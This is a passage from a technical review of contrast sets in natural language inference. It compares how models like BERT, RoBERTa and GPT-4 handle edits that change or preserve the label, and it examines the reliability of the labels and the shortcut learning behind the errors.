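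Two judges, gpt-5-mini again and gemini-2.5-flash, then checked whether the edit was small, the new premise sounded natural and the label was right. A single rejection was enough to discard an item. This left 14,631 edited items for training and 468 for validation. Román Jaimes also checked the validation items by hand but does not report how often the labels were correct.

Requiring both judges to agree removes an item when only one judge makes a mistake, but not when both make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a real risk here because one of the judges is the model that wrote the edits.

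The judges' instructions are a bigger concern. Each judge had to treat the new premise as a complete description of the scene, so anything it leaves out "does NOT exist". Román Jaimes argues that datasets made from captions work this way, but SNLI's own instructions are less strict. In their example of the two dogs in a field, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The premise mentions no stick, so a judge following the stricter rule would have to choose contradiction. The original items still have the labels people gave them under the looser rule. Some pairs may therefore mix two standards, and a model could lose points for correctly applying the standard it learned from SNLI.

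Other pipelines do not check the correct label at all. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, had a language model rewrite SNLI sentences to get a target label from a BERT classifier, with feedback after each failed attempt. They count an edit as valid if BERT's prediction changes. This suits their purpose of explaining what a classifier responds to, but it would be a bad way to build a contrast set, because it would discard the items on which BERT wrongly repeats its old answer, and those are the items a contrast set is meant to find. In one of their better runs on SNLI premises, 59.6% of the edits changed BERT's prediction. Some of the remaining 40.4% may have changed the correct label even though BERT's prediction stayed the same.

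### A logic solver

Logic puzzles allow a stronger check. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, translated each puzzle into formulas and changed one operator, such as "less than" to "greater than". A solver then computed the answer to the new puzzle, which showed whether the edit had changed the label. A language model then revised the original sentence to match the new formula. For example, it changed "right" to "left" in "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book".

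The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas match the English. Three annotators accepted 89 of 90 rewritten sentences, and the error in the other came from an original formula that misrepresented its sentence. Thatikonda and colleagues also corrected the formulas for about 10% of the problems they used from one dataset, and the official answers to six of the 224 law-school admission questions they used from another. The solver is therefore useful for checking the original labels as well as the new ones.

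Doing the same for SNLI or MNLI would be hard. A solver can only use what someone has written as a formula, and people reading NLI examples use much unstated knowledge, such as that fields are outdoors and that a dog asleep on a couch is not running. The puzzles avoid this problem because they contain everything needed to solve them.

### When the label rules fail

Li and colleagues had three experts check the inferred labels of 100 randomly chosen edited pairs. The experts agreed with 79% of the labels overall, 92% for label-preserving edits and 76% for label-changing ones. These figures imply that only about 20 of the pairs were label-preserving, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The direction makes sense because a label-preserving edit keeps the relation between the sentences, which makes its label about as reliable as the original, while the label after a label-changing edit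 depends on a general rule about tense or "may", and such rules have exceptions.

The tense rule assumes that events at different times have little bearing on each other. Li and colleagues give a counterexample themselves, pairing the premise "Alice died" with the hypothesis "Alice will be eating". The rule labels this pair neutral, but it is a contradiction because dead people do not eat.

The rule for "may" has exceptions too. Suppose the premise is "The dogs may be running through a field" and the hypothesis is "There are dogs". The rule again gives neutral, since "may" leaves open whether the dogs are running. But the dogs exist either way, so the correct label is still entailment. Some SNLI items probably have this problem, because hypotheses with "there is" or "there are" are common in the dataset and their most common label is entailment.

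If the experts are right, a model that answered every item correctly would, because of these errors, score 92% on the label-preserving edits and 76% on the label-changing ones, a 16-point gap without any shortcut. A larger gap in a real model's scores on these items still needs an explanation, but part of it will come from the labels.

### One scene or two

The convention that both sentences describe the same scene matters for entailment as well as contradiction. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a tourist who visited New York and another about a tourist who visited "the city". The first sentence entails the second only if "the city" is New York.

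Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, found a more surprising case in SNLI. The premise is about a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction, but the label would be neutral without the convention.

Williams and colleagues expected this to cause trouble in MNLI, where the premises are often abstract and no photograph links the sentences. They doubted that anyone could write rules for it that untrained workers would understand. But after some trial and error with the instructions, their workers agreed with one another about as often as SNLI's had.

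The convention still leaves some cases open. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a pair in which both sentences mention a "Mughal Prime Minister". If both mentions refer to the same person, the pair is a contradiction. But Nur Jahan's father and husband could both have held the post at different times, which would make the pair neutral.

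Edits can unintentionally break the convention. When LIT puts the premise in the future and the hypothesis in the past, the sentences can no longer describe the same moment, so a contradiction is supposed to become neutral. A reader used to treating the two sentences as captions of one photograph might overlook the tenses and keep the old label, which was correct under that convention. This may account for some of the labels that the experts rejected, although Li and colleagues do not break the disagreements down by cause.

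### How often people disagree

People do not always agree on one label, even for unedited items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label.

The ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value if people disagree only through carelessness, but form separate clusters if they understand the pair in different ways. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both patterns to most of the ratings and tested them on ten held-back ratings. Most pairs had a single cluster, but 20% had a second one with more than a fifth of the weight, and these extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. For example, people were split on whether swatting something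 has to be forceful. More votes would not settle such a case, because new voters would split in the same way.

They also converted the slider positions into three labels and compared the majority label with the original. The two matched for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MNLI pairs. Some of the mismatches probably come from dividing a continuous scale into three equal parts.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 votes per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. The new majority label differed from the old label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". The old label was entailment,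 but 93 of the 100 new votes were for neutral. Other items had no clear winner. Annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral on whether a person gliding with a parachute is "falling to safety".

Those percentages do not apply to the datasets as a whole, because Nie and colleagues chose only items on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set. These are minimums, since new votes might also change labels on the other items. The true figures are probably not much higher, because people disagreed far less when Nie and colleagues collected 50 votes each on 100 SNLI items whose five original labels all matched.

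Chen and colleagues examined 1,000 of the ChaosNLI items and found that nearly half were ambiguous about whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. The workers who voted on these items were not told to assume that they do. Chen and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity explains part of the disagreement, which is plausible, but their main statistic does not show it. They correlate an item's votes for contradiction with its votes for neutral, and treat a value close to −1 as a sign of agreement. For SNLI, the correlation was −0.61 on the ambiguous items and −0.23 on the rest, so by their standard people agreed more on the ambiguous items. The standard is also doubtful, because if every voter chose either contradiction or neutral, the correlation would be −1 however evenly the votes were split.

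Giving people more context has not reduced their disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people pairs of single words, then the same words in sentences, then with a full paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, avoided that problem by using pictures. They chose 225 SNLI items labeled neutral and had the same five people judge each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the photograph it describes. With the photograph, disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85, with no clear change on average. With the caption alone, the majority label changed from neutral to entailment for 31 of the 225 items. People were fairly sure of their answers even when they disagreed. For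 the captions, average confidence was 4.7 out of 6 on items with a three-to-two split, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed.

Avoiding words like "not", "every" and "most" would not remove the disputed items either. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged such words in ChaosNLI and found that they account for only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagree. The result may not carry over to ordinary items, because ChaosNLI contains only items that had already divided their annotators.

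### What disputed labels do to a score

Edited items usually get less checking than originals. The SNLI and MNLI test items have five votes each. The edits of Kaushik and colleagues had three, Román Jaimes used two models, and LIT applied a rule and checked a sample. People may also disagree more about edited items, because a small edit that changes the label puts the item close to the boundary between two labels, and people may not all draw that boundary in the same place.

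Contrast consistency is especially sensitive to wrong labels, because one is enough to make a model fail the whole set. In the data from Kaushik and colleagues, each original forms a set of five with its four edits. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the labels are wrong and that the errors are independent. Then about 77% of the sets (0.95⁵) would have five correct labels, so a model that made no mistakes would have a contrast consistency of about 77%. With one edit per original, as in Román Jaimes's pairs, the figure would be about 90%.

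## How much accuracy is lost when the label changes, and when it does not?

Li and colleagues' study of grammar-based edits allows the most direct comparison, because it tested the same models on both label-changing and label-preserving items. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on unedited pairs from MNLI or SNLI, then tested them on development items before and after each edit. Like the other studies in this section, theirs describes models of its time, in this case 2020.

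### Edits made by a grammar

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from RoBERTa-large, the most accurate of the four models on ordinary items.

| Edit | Correct label | MNLI, original | MNLI, edited | SNLI, original | SNLI, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It-cleft in both sentences | Stays the same | 91.86 | 85.17 | 93.91 | 92.03 |
| Passive in both sentences | Stays the same | 95.28 | 90.99 | 94.99 | 92.23 |
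| Future premise, past hypothesis | Becomes neutral | 93.21 | 5.43 | 97.30 | 3.60 |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | Becomes neutral | 91.60 | 41.98 | 95.77 | 30.28 |
| "May" in the premise | Becomes neutral | 90.90 | 15.13 | 95.91 | 5.41 |

RoBERTa-large lost between 2 and 7 points of accuracy on the label-preserving edits and between 50 and 94 on the label-changing edits. The MNLI scores are for the genres in the training data, but the pattern was the same in the other genres, where accuracy fell from 92.12% to 85.91% for it-clefts and from 93.41% to 12.43% for "may". The scores on the originals differ from row to row because the grammar could apply each edit to only some of the items.

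Li and colleagues describe the two tense edits inconsistently. The rows above follow their table of examples, in which the edit with the 5.43% score has a future premise and a past hypothesis. Their running text reverses these tenses. The examples are probably right, because the notation for the "may" edit also puts the premise first. If the text is right, the two tense rows should be swapped, but both losses are still far larger than those from clefts and passives.

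Accuracy depends heavily on the order of the tenses. The same rule makes the label neutral in both orders, but RoBERTa-large scored 5% on one and 42% on the other. The other three models had a similar gap. So the accuracy lost when an edit changes the label varies, even for one model, one dataset and one grammatical feature.

The published scores also reveal how often the model got both halves of a pair right. As before, a and b are the accuracies on the originals and the edited items, and j is the share of pairs with both answers right. If c is the consistency score of Li and colleagues, which seems to count pairs with both answers wrong as well, then

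c = j + (1 − a − b + j), and therefore j = (a + b + c − 1) / 2

On MNLI, contrast consistency is 90.1% for passives and 84.0% for it-clefts, but 34.0% for a past premise with a future hypothesis, 8.1% for "may" and 1.8% for a future premise with a past hypothesis. In the last case, RoBERTa-large got 206 of the 221 original pairs right, but only four of those 206 after the edit. The scores do not show whether its other 202 answers stayed the same or moved to the opposite label.

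Every label-changing edit turned a non-neutral item into a neutral one. A model that ignored the edits and repeated its original answers would therefore be right only where it had wrongly labeled the original neutral, which is at most 15 of the 221 pairs (6.8%). RoBERTa-large scored 5.4%, so it did no better on this change of tense than the edit-ignoring baseline.

The stronger models did no better on the edited items. With "may" in the premise, all four models scored between 13% and 15% on MNLI. On SNLI, accuracy on the edited items fell as the models improved, from 8.6% for the smaller BERT to 7.0%, 6.0% and then 5.4% for RoBERTa-large, while accuracy on the originals rose from 92.5% to 95.9%. The edit can turn a wrong "neutral" answer into a right one, and a model that makes fewer mistakes on the originals has fewer such answers.

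Combining edits changed accuracy little. When Li and colleagues added a cleft or a passive to the future premise and past hypothesis, RoBERTa-large scored 6.2% with the cleft and 6.8% with the passive on MNLI. With a past premise and future hypothesis, the same additions lowered its score from 42% to 34% and 33%. These drops are slightly larger than those from clefts and passives alone.

Wrong labels account for some of the loss, since experts rejected about 24% of the labels that the rules assigned after label-changing edits. If RoBERTa-large was right on all the wrongly labelled items, its accuracy on MNLI would be about 39% for "may" and 29% for a future premise with a past hypothesis, compared with more than 90% on the originals. These estimates assume that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the edits, but the experts checked only 100 pairs, so one edit could have many more wrong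 labels than another.

### The same word with and without an effect

The two groups of edits use different constructions, which weakens this comparison. Models might find "may" and mixed tenses harder than clefts and passives for reasons unrelated to the label. A fairer test would make the same kind of edit in both groups.

She, Bowman and colleagues (2023) did this with negation in *ScoNe*. They started from 1,202 existing pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise except that one noun is more general or more specific. They turned each pair into a set of six by adding zero, one or two negations to both sentences. In some of the six, that noun is within the scope of a negation (the part of the sentence whose meaning it reverses), and in others the negation applies to something else.

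The premises below, slightly shortened, come from one set. Each hypothesis repeats its premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse". The last two columns show the accuracy of two encoders over all the test sets.

| Condition | Premise | Correct label | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No negation | The cowboy fell off a horse. | Neutral | 82.0 | 96.5 |
| One negation, not affecting the noun | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | Neutral | 86.0 | 97.0 |
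| Two negations, neither affecting the noun | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | Neutral | 81.5 | 97.0 |
| Two negations that cancel out | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | Neutral | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| One negation, affecting the noun | The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | Entailment | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Two negations, one affecting the noun | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | Entailment | 5.0 | 5.0 |

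The first pair is neutral because the horse may or may not have been a racehorse. The next three are also neutral because the cowboy still fell off a horse. The negations in the second and third concern his fears, age and pride, and the two in the fourth cancel out. In the last two pairs, he did not fall off any horse, so he did not fall off a racehorse, and the label changes to entailment. Other sets put "racehorse" in the premise and "horse" in the hypothesis, so their labels are reversed.

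DeBERTa is a later encoder in the same family as BERT. The version that She and colleagues tested was trained for NLI on MNLI, ANLI and a dataset of fact-checking claims. It scored between 81.5% and 91.0% in the four conditions where ignoring the negation gives the right answer, and 5.0% in the two where it gives the wrong answer. The gap was even wider for RoBERTa, which scored about 97% in the first four conditions and 3% and 5% in the other two.

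Sentence length and awkwardness cannot explain RoBERTa's errors, because it did very well on sentences like the long, complicated premise about the cowboy's age and pride but almost always failed on ones like "The cowboy did not fall off a horse". The presence of "not" cannot explain them either. The second and fifth conditions both contain one "not", but RoBERTa scored 97.0% in one and 3.0% in the other. The two conditions differ in whether the negation changes the relation between the sentences.

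Scores of 3% to 5% are also much worse than guessing. The labels in each condition are split about equally between entailment and neutral, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. A program that deleted every negation and then compared the nouns would score 100% in the first four conditions and 0% in the last two, close to RoBERTa's actual scores.

Averaging over the six conditions would hide most of this. RoBERTa's average is 65.8%, which would suggest that it is unreliable on negation in general. Contrast consistency would be more informative because it can't exceed a model's score on its worst condition, which is 3% for RoBERTa and 5% for DeBERTa.

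ScoNe tests a narrow skill, because the key difference is always between a general noun and a specific one, and most of the negations are the word "not". But within that range, it provides better evidence than the grammar-based edits that the loss in accuracy depends on whether the label changes.

### Edits made by people

Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs so that the label changed. To see how well ordinary training prepares a model for these edited pairs, they fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on different amounts of unedited SNLI data. They also trained an older type of network on hypotheses alone.

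| Model | Training pairs | Originals | New premise | New hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| BERT | 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| BERT | 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| Hypothesis-only network | 500,000 | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |

With the full training data, BERT lost 36 points when the premise was new and 16 when the hypothesis was. Training on 300 times as many pairs raised all of its scores, but the loss on new premises grew slightly, from 32.5 points to 36.1.

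These losses are serious, but much smaller than those from "may" or a change of tense. Each original has two new premises, one for each label it did not have. A model that ignored the edits and repeated its original answer would get both new premises wrong if that answer had been right, and one right if it had been wrong. BERT was wrong on 9.6% of the originals, so it would have scored about 5% on the new premises by repeating its answers. It actually scored 54.3%, so it responded correctly to many of the edits.

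The workers' edits may have been easier to notice. For example, one edit changed a premise from a woman cutting something with scissors to a woman reading something about scissors, which is more obvious than changing "is" to "may be".

The hypothesis-only network scored 15.4% on new premises, almost exactly what the same arithmetic predicts. It was wrong on 31.0% of the originals, and half of that is 15.5%. It never received the premise, so the edit could not change its predictions. On new hypotheses it scored 53.2%, compared with 34.6% for always giving the most common label. The rewritten hypotheses therefore contain their own cues to the label, and BERT could have used them for some of its 74.3%.

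BERT's accuracy is 90.4% on the originals but 54.3% on new premises, and its contrast consistency on the full sets of five can be no higher than that second figure.

The dataset has no label-preserving rewrites to compare with, so some of the 36 points could come from the rewriting itself. New workers may phrase things differently from the people who wrote the originals, and a model might be less accurate on their sentences even if the label had stayed the same.

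### Statements about clinical trials

In the 2024 competition on NLI4CT-P, by contrast, systems seem to have handled label-changing edits better than label-preserving ones. Jullien and colleagues compare 25 systems that judged statements about breast cancer trials. On average, the systems scored 0.719 for faithfulness, which concerns label-changing edits, and 0.67 for consistency, which concerns label-preserving ones. The gap was wider among the ten systems that did best on the original statements, which averaged 0.835 and 0.751. Two systems used GPT-4 and averaged 0.91 and 0.76. But a system built on BART, a much smaller model from 2019, scored only 0.03 for faithfulness and 0.39 for consistency.

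As defined, these two scores are not directly comparable, because only faithfulness excludes edits whose original the system got wrong. But the published scores do not follow these definitions. The organisers explain in an *Erratum* (2024) that their code compared each answer with the correct label instead of the system's answer to the original. The published "consistency" scores are therefore ordinary accuracy on label-preserving edits.

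The faithfulness scores also appear to be ordinary accuracy. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Liu and Thoma, 2024) reports 864 label-changing items. Its faithfulness scores, and the many in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Gema, Hong and colleagues, 2024), all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 864. If the scores left out items whose originals a model had got wrong, the total would differ from model to model.

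Comparing the two accuracies is still misleading, because the two groups of items have different mixes of correct labels. All 864 label-changing items began as entailments and ended as contradictions, since the organisers made them by turning supported statements into false ones. The label counts that Gema and colleagues give for the whole test set imply that the 4,136 label-preserving items consist of 2,545 contradictions and 1,591 entailments. A system that answers "contradiction" too often will therefore do better on the label-changing items than on the label-preserving ones, whether or not it detects the edits.

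The table compares some of the results with two imagined systems that always give the same answer.

| System | Label-changing edits | Label-preserving edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "contradiction" | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Meditron-7B, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, average of two systems | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Average of 25 systems | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| BART | 0.03 | 0.39 |
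| Always "entailment" | 0.00 | 0.38 |

BART's scores are almost the same as if it had predicted "entailment" every time. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model that Gema and colleagues prompted without solved examples, also scored close to this. Meditron-7B, a medical language model that they fine-tuned, had the opposite bias. It had one of the highest faithfulness scores but did very badly on the original statements, as would be expected if it predicted "contradiction" for nearly everything.

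The BART figures may not come from the team's main system. *CLaC at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Marks, 2024) reports in its abstract that the team ranked first for faithfulness, in the middle for consistency and low on the originals. Jullien and colleagues note that teams usually put their highest-scoring results on the leaderboard, whether or not these came from the system their paper describes. The 0.03 could therefore belong to a different model from the same team.

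Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, suspected a bias of this kind in their own system, which used prompts with the language model SOLAR. Without solved examples in the prompt, the system scored 0.90 on label-changing edits and 0.72 on label-preserving ones. Adding two solved examples lowered the first score to 0.83 and left the second unchanged, while performance on the originals improved. They point out that a model could get a high faithfulness score by predicting "contradiction" more often when a statement's wording is unfamiliar.

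GPT-4 was clearly not giving the same answer every time, since no constant answer could score 0.76 on the label-preserving edits. But it may also have tended to answer "contradiction". The GPT-4 system of Gema and colleagues was right on 94.8% of the label-changing items, which are all contradictions, and on 77.5% of the label-preserving items. If it was also right on 94.8% of the contradictions among the label-preserving items, it got only about half of the entailments right.

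A better comparison keeps both the type of edit and the correct answer the same. This is possible because the organisers also wrote contradictions of statements that were already false and labelled the new statements as contradictions too, so the label did not change. People checked the edits, but some of these labels might still be wrong, since a statement that contradicts a false one can be true. The table gives the scores for the systems of Liu and Thoma and of Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues on edits whose correct label is "contradiction".

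| System | Edit | Label changes | Label stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and Thoma | Reworded contradiction | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Liu and Thoma | Changed number or unit | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues | Reworded contradiction | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues | Changed number or unit | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The differences are about five points and go in both directions. For these two systems, it made little difference whether the label had changed, as long as the correct answer was "contradiction". In ScoNe, by contrast, a label change turned nearly perfect scores into almost total failure. The competition had no edits that changed the label from contradiction to entailment, so its results cannot show how the systems would handle them.

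The average for label-preserving edits is also low because some of those edits are questionable. In more than a third of them, the organisers appended a medical definition to the statement. For example, one statement about how many patients responded to a drug ends with a definition of a rare bladder tumour and the remark that most tumours are benign. Jullien and colleagues treat such additions as true and therefore harmless. But the trial report doesn't support them, so a careful reader could deny that it entails the whole text. The system of Liu and Thoma got 57% of these items right, compared with 80% of ordinary paraphrases. It generated about ten chains of reasoning and took a majority vote. For the bladder tumour example, seven out of ten chains ended in "contradiction".

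Some of the numerical paraphrases are inexact. One turns nine months into 36 weeks, though nine months is about 39 weeks. Another turns "over 1/2 patients" into "over 0.5 patients", which literally means something else. Liu and Thoma's system got 72% of the numerical paraphrases right. They found that it often rejected statements because of such conversions, though by a strict standard some of those rejections were correct.

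### Synonyms

Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 17.4 points in one study, although it should be about the safest kind of label-preserving edit. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (Sanwal, 2024) used a program to replace verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Although the title refers to large language models, the model tested was ELECTRA-small, which dates from 2020. Its accuracy fell from 89.9% to 72.5%. By comparison, clefts and passives lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by no more than 7 points.

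If the synonyms preserve the labels, ELECTRA-small is over-sensitive. Sanwal instead describes the problem as too much stability when the meaning changes, which is the opposite fault.

The published examples raise doubts about the labels. In one, the premise describes a man talking on a cellphone, and the hypothesis "A man talks on a cellphone" becomes "A man babbles on a cellphone". Sanwal keeps the label entailment and counts the model's answer of neutral as a mistake. But people can talk without babbling, so neutral is the better answer. WordNet lists the two verbs together, but in the sense of giving away secrets. A program that ignores which sense a sentence uses will make many replacements like this.

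In another example, a woman is painting stars on a picture of the American flag, and "The woman is sewing" becomes "The woman is a tailor". The original is a contradiction because she is painting at that moment. The new sentence is about her occupation, and tailors can paint, so the model was again right to answer neutral. A third example replaces "plaid" with "tartan" and "smiling" with "grin". The resulting sentence is ungrammatical, and its label depends on how strictly the reader defines tartan.

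The model was clearly wrong in only one of the four examples. In that example's premise, two small children open presents on Christmas Day, and the edit replaces "unhappy" with "dejected" in the hypothesis about them. Nothing in the premise establishes their mood, but the model changed its answer from neutral to entailment.

Sanwal reviewed the edited sentences for grammar and coherence, but that review could miss a changed label. If the model was still 89.9% accurate where the label survived, and never predicted the old label where it had changed, a score of 72.5% would require about 19% of the edits to have changed the label, since 0.899 × (1 − 0.19) is about 0.73. These examples make an error rate of one in five plausible for automatic synonyms, but four examples chosen to illustrate the model's errors cannot establish it. Having people relabel a random sample of the edited pairs would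 show how much of the 17-point loss comes from model errors rather than outdated labels.

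## Why do label-changing edits usually cost more?

A model that ignored every edit would keep all of its accuracy on edits that preserve the label and lose nearly all of it on edits that change the label. RoBERTa's scores on the grammar-based edits and on ScoNe are close to this pattern.

### What the edit-ignoring baseline predicts

Suppose a model has accuracy a on the original examples and gives the same answers after they are edited. If the edits leave the correct labels unchanged, its accuracy is still a. If the edits change the correct labels, every right answer becomes wrong, and a wrong answer becomes right only if it happens to match the new label, so the model's accuracy is at most 1 − a.

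With two labels, a wrong answer to the original always matches the new label, so the score is exactly 1 − a. With three labels, the score can be lower. For example, a model that answers "contradiction" to an entailed original and keeps that answer will still be wrong if the edit makes the item neutral.

The gap between the two scores is therefore at least

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

If a model ignores label-changing edits, its accuracy drops by 40 points when it scores 70% on the originals and by 80 points when it scores 90%. The drop is therefore larger for models that are more accurate on the originals.

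The table applies this to the label-changing edits of Li and colleagues. The third column is 1 − a, the highest score RoBERTa-large could get by repeating its answers.

| Dataset | Edit | Limit for repeated answers (%) | Actual score (%) | Both answers right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | Future premise, past hypothesis | 6.79 | 5.43 | 1.8 |
| MNLI | "May" in the premise | 9.10 | 15.13 | 8.1 |
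| MNLI | Past premise, future hypothesis | 8.40 | 41.98 | 34.0 |
| SNLI | Future premise, past hypothesis | 2.70 | 3.60 | 0.9 |
| SNLI | "May" in the premise | 4.09 | 5.41 | 2.0 |
| SNLI | Past premise, future hypothesis | 4.23 | 30.28 | 26.8 |

The last column is the clearest test because the two labels in each pair differ, so a model that gives the same answer to both examples scores zero. RoBERTa-large changed its answer correctly in every pair counted there.

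Combining a future premise with a past hypothesis had almost no effect on RoBERTa-large's predictions. On SNLI, the model was right both before and after this edit in only one of 111 pairs. The word "may" also usually had no effect, though the model responded correctly to it in about one MNLI pair in twelve. With a past premise and a future hypothesis, it responded correctly in about a third of the MNLI pairs and a quarter of the SNLI pairs, far above the baseline.

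Saying that a model "ignored" an edit is an interpretation, because the scores do not show whether it repeated its original answer or switched between "entailment" and "contradiction". Switching seems unlikely after an edit as small as adding "may", but only a count of changed answers would rule it out.

RoBERTa-large did respond to some changes in grammar. Rewriting sentences as it-clefts changed the model's answer in at least 9% of the MNLI pairs, although the correct label stayed the same in all of them.

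In ScoNe, RoBERTa's results fit the baseline closely. Repeating its answers would score at most 3.5% when a negation changes the label, and it scored 3.0% and 5.0%. DeBERTa scored 82.0% without negation, so repeating its answers would score at most 18.0%, but it scored only 5.0%. Either negation changed some of its answers for the worse, or many of its mistakes without negation were "contradiction", which is never a correct label in ScoNe.

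### Why a shortcut leaves the answer unchanged

Suppose a model has learned that "sleeping" in a hypothesis means contradiction. It correctly predicts contradiction for the premise "The dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The dogs are sleeping". Rewriting the premise as an it-cleft, "It is the dogs that are running through a field", doesn't change the label, so the model is still right. Changing the premise to "The dogs may be running through a field" makes the label neutral, but the model still predicts contradiction because "sleeping" is still in the hypothesis.

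So a single shortcut can produce a high score on label-preserving edits and a very low one on label-changing edits.

McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, shows this for word overlap. Its 30,000 items are made from sentence templates and test three versions of the overlap rule. The rule predicts entailment for every item, which is right half the time. The table gives the accuracy on HANS of a BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI, where it scored 84%.

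| The rule predicts entailment if the hypothesis is | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule is right (%) | Accuracy where the rule is wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any set of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
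| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

Guessing would score 50% in each of the last two columns. The closest thing in HANS to a label-changing edit is the pair of templates with passive premises. In one, the premise and hypothesis both mean that tourists supported the authors. In the other, the hypothesis reverses who helped whom in the premise. BERT's accuracy was 100% on the first template and 0% on the second, so it labelled almost every hypothesis as entailed regardless of who did what.

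Difficulty does not explain the difference. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was 75% where the correct answer was entailment and 77% where it was not. BERT also did better on some templates than it would have by following the overlap rule alone. It correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from a clause after words like "if" and "unless", so it had learned some exceptions.

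McCoy and colleagues argue that most of the problem lies in the training data. The same BERT model does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to tell a sentence's subject from its object. It probably had the information it needed about who did what, but MNLI has too few examples in which that information changes the label.

### Why training does not correct it

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) give a more general explanation, based on image classifiers. They studied under-sensitivity, which they call excessive invariance.

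To find such cases, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can also run backwards, from its output to an image. One part of the output determines the class, and the classifier ignores the other. They took the first part from one image and the second part from another, then ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first image.

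They trace the problem to the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a model for making the correct labels more probable. Call the part of the output that the classifier uses z_s and the part it ignores z_n. If I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, then what the input x reveals about the label y splits into two terms:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

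Ordinary training increases the first term. The second term is what the ignored part could still add, and the training objective doesn't force the model to use it. If a shortcut already predicts nearly all the training labels, the second term is small, and learning to use the ignored information would hardly reduce the model's training errors. But in a contrast set, that information decides the answer for most items.

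The argument is about the training objective, not images, so it should also apply to NLI encoders, which are fine-tuned with the same objective. It also does not depend on a shortage of data. In a toy version of the task, with points on two spheres of different sizes, a network reached 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

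Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, found under-sensitivity in a large BERT model that answers questions about a paragraph. One paragraph says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When the question was what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the model gave the same answer with 99% probability.

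They searched for such questions automatically, replacing a name with another name of the same type or a word with another of the same part of speech. A search succeeded only if the replacement made the model's old answer more probable. Trying up to 32 replacement names succeeded for 34% of the questions, and longer searches succeeded for more than half. Replacing ordinary words succeeded for up to 95%.

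Many of these altered questions were faulty. Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful cases of each type and found that 84% of the name replacements and 51% of the word replacements produced a sensible question with a different answer or no answer. The success rates also come from a search for failures, so they measure how easy it is to find an edit that the model ignores rather than how often the model ignores such edits.

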